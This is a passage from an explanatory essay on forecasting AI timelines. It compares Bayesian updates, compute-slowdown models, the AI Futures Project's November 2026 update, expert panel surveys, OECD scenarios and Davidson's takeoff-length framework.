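The same reasoning applies to an unusually fast year. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that a lasting acceleration has begun, in which case every year will be fast. Otherwise a year is fast only if a new component arrives, which has a 39% chance. One fast year then raises the probability of a lasting acceleration from 20% to 39%, and a second raises it to 62%. Under these assumptions, a fast year is stronger evidence of a lasting change than a flat one, because fast years are less common than flat ones when no lasting change has occurred.

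But noise can also look like an acceleration. If 38% of years without a new component produced false alarms, the rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations, one apparently fast year would raise the 20% only to 29%.

### Forecasts with a peak and a long tail

Todd thinks the yearly chance of a breakthrough will drop substantially if AI hasn't taken over much of its own development by about 2028 to 2032. AI has improved quickly because companies have rapidly increased the compute and the number of researchers behind it, and he expects both to grow more slowly from around 2030. He therefore rejects the common assumption that if AGI doesn't arrive in the next five years, it is about as likely to arrive in the five after that. Unlike Lindy's law, his argument includes a cause for the slowdown and an approximate date.

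Suppose the chance of transformative AI is 10% in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The next table compares a forecast in which this stays constant with one in which it falls to 4% after 2030:

| Period | Constant 10% a year | 4% a year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 34% | 34% |
| 2031 to 2034 | 23% | 10% |
| 2035 to 2038 | 15% | 8% |
| Later or never | 28% | 47% |

In the last column, the most likely period is the next four years, but the median date is 2037. The median summarizes such a forecast poorly, because the chance that transformative AI arrives in 2037 itself is only 2%. Two people with that median could also need very different plans if one expected a small, steady risk each year and the other expected the risk to be concentrated before 2031.

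Todd's own very rough probabilities are 40% for transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades of useful but limited AI. He says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

To work out what slower compute growth would do to METR's trend, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by making the time horizon depend on effective compute. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and ideas may get harder to find. After a while, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute for experiments. Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that

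growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line but levelled off slightly at the top. They don't consider the test decisive.

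Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. At 50% success, a one-month horizon would arrive four years later than the simple trend suggests, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the horizon's growth happens after compute growth has slowed. If the slight levelling off in the test is real, both delays would be even longer.

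These dates have aged badly because the horizon has grown much faster than the seven-month doubling they started from. The reasoning can be updated with Todd's figures. He says compute for AI is tripling each year, and that if chip-making equipment becomes the bottleneck, growth could fall to about 50% a year from 2029. Under the proportional rule, a four-month doubling time would then lengthen to about 11 months. The next table starts from Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026:

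| 80% time horizon | Doubling every 4 months throughout | Every 11 months from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| One work-year | June 2029 | March 2030 |
| Ten work-years | July 2030 | April 2033 |

The slowdown comes too late to affect the first threshold, costs nine months at the second and almost three years at the third.

The proportional rule may be too strict, though. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and labour doesn't, which rules out a self-sustaining loop in AI research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed c. If AI labour can partly replace compute in research, progress might not slow as much as it does in the table.

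### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) each expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

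They reached this forecast by several methods:

| What the method extends | Curve it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | Recent pace continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
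| Research gain per ECI point | The gain per point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Self-sustaining loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | Automation speeds up progress | February 2027 |

None of the curves levels off before the threshold. By the rule about ceilings, this would matter little if the ceiling for AI research were well above the best human researchers, but it leaves out the possibility that AI stalls just short of matching them. The six methods are also less independent than they appear. Several use data from Anthropic or its staff, and METR's report was the largest influence on the new forecasts.

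Small differences in the data can shift the dates a lot. According to Todd, surveys at Anthropic show the speed-up in coding rising from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. In August, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the speed-up minus 1. On the Anthropic figures, that quantity rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. If that trend continued, a 20-fold speed-up would be five months away. Todd reports that the group estimated that AI had made coders about twice as productive and that a 20-fold speed-up would come in 2028.

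Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Their earlier model had not anticipated this. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. After such a miss, a forecaster should put much more weight on explanations outside the model. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that the model was missing something that would make such a speed-up 40% likely. Bayes' rule would raise that 10% to at least 53%.

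The filtered version of the model doesn't solve this problem. It keeps only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 by November, which discards more than 96% of the futures in the group's most aggressive forecast. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because the remaining futures were accelerating less steeply. The measurement might also be wrong, since METR's estimate with other developers' models included implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3.

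Others moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks much of the evidence was available months earlier, and that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in that community, the consensus is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

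### An expert panel and four scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In April and May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

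According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without that condition. Multiplying the 50% conditional chance by 80% gives a 40% overall chance by 2050, and the overall chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s.

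The definition explains some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not most of it, and the larger disagreement is about the curve of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is about as demanding, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Taken together, the panel's answers about METR's 80% horizon imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, close to a plateau. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months, and eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take at least two and a half years. These medians come from separate questions, so no single expert may have had this path in mind.

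Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, nearly what experts had expected for the end of the year. Even at seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours by about March 2027. This is evidence against the panel's view of the next few years, but weaker evidence against its date for AGI, which may depend on occupations that METR's tasks don't cover. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of experts and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and none seems especially reliable.

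The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has avoided choosing a curve. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), one of its working papers, sets out four scenarios and gives no probabilities:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, with substantial human support |
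| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks |

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of their four scenarios. But their evidence ends in October 2025, and by early 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, already within the slow scenario's range for 2030. If AI progress stopped today, it would plateau at a higher level than they described, at least in software. Their scenarios also cover creativity, social interaction and robotics, which time horizons don't measure. AI could easily match one scenario in software and a slower one in robotics.

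### Which event does the forecast date?

These forecasts date different events, some in a single sector and some across the whole economy:

| Forecast | Event | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces human researchers | One sector |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long time horizon | Mainly software |
| Todd | AI with transformative effects | Research or the wider economy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Every mainly non-physical occupation |

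An event that requires automating every occupation cannot happen until the last one is automated. Suppose each of ten sectors has a 90% chance of full automation by a certain year. If the sectors were independent, the chance that all ten would be automated by then would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, while at least one almost certainly would be. Real sectors are not independent, because a better general-purpose model helps all of them, so the gap between the two probabilities is narrower. But a forecaster can still expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI, on the panel's definition, in the 2040s without contradiction.

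Measured output could lag too. In the five-sector economy with weak links, a tenfold rise in one sector raised the total by only 22%. Economists studying the total would have seen only a few years of good growth, even though people working in that sector had lived through a takeoff.

### From partial to full automation

Takeoff length also depends on the gap between AI that can do some of the work and AI that can do all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point at which it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Takeoff length is then roughly a distance divided by a speed:

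years of takeoff ≈ gap in effective compute / yearly growth in effective compute

Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20% automation and full automation is four orders of magnitude, meaning that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible and acknowledges that his evidence is weak. For example, GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggest about two.

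If people keep investing but AI doesn't help with the research, Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would take eight years. In his full model, AI speeds up software, hardware and the economy that pays for both, which shortens takeoff to five years. When he lets all the assumptions vary, the median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years. Most of the spread between a sudden takeoff and a slow one therefore comes from numbers nobody knows well, above all the size of the gap.

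Davidson estimates a longer takeoff in AI research than in the wider economy, with a median of 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research and 2.9 years for tasks in general. Research tasks may be easier to automate, so AI could already do 40% of them by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. An observer inside an AI company would therefore date the start of takeoff earlier than an economist would.

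A slowdown in compute would lengthen takeoff as well as delay it. If growth in compute fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, and algorithms slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow 2.6-fold a year instead of about 13-fold. Crossing four orders of magnitude would then take almost ten years instead of 3.6, though AI's help with research would shorten both times. So if AI reaches 20% automation before inputs slow down, takeoff could be over in a few years, but if it gets there in the mid-2030s, takeoff could last a decade.

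A plateau partway across the gap might still transform the economy. Suppose automation rises steadily with each order of magnitude and AI stops improving halfway, when it can do 60% of cognitive tasks. In a simplified version of Davidson's model that leaves out machinery and equipment, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least

1 / (1 − x)

because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. At 60%, output would rise at least 2.5-fold once workers had moved and firms had adopted the technology, even though takeoff, by Davidson's definition, would never finish.
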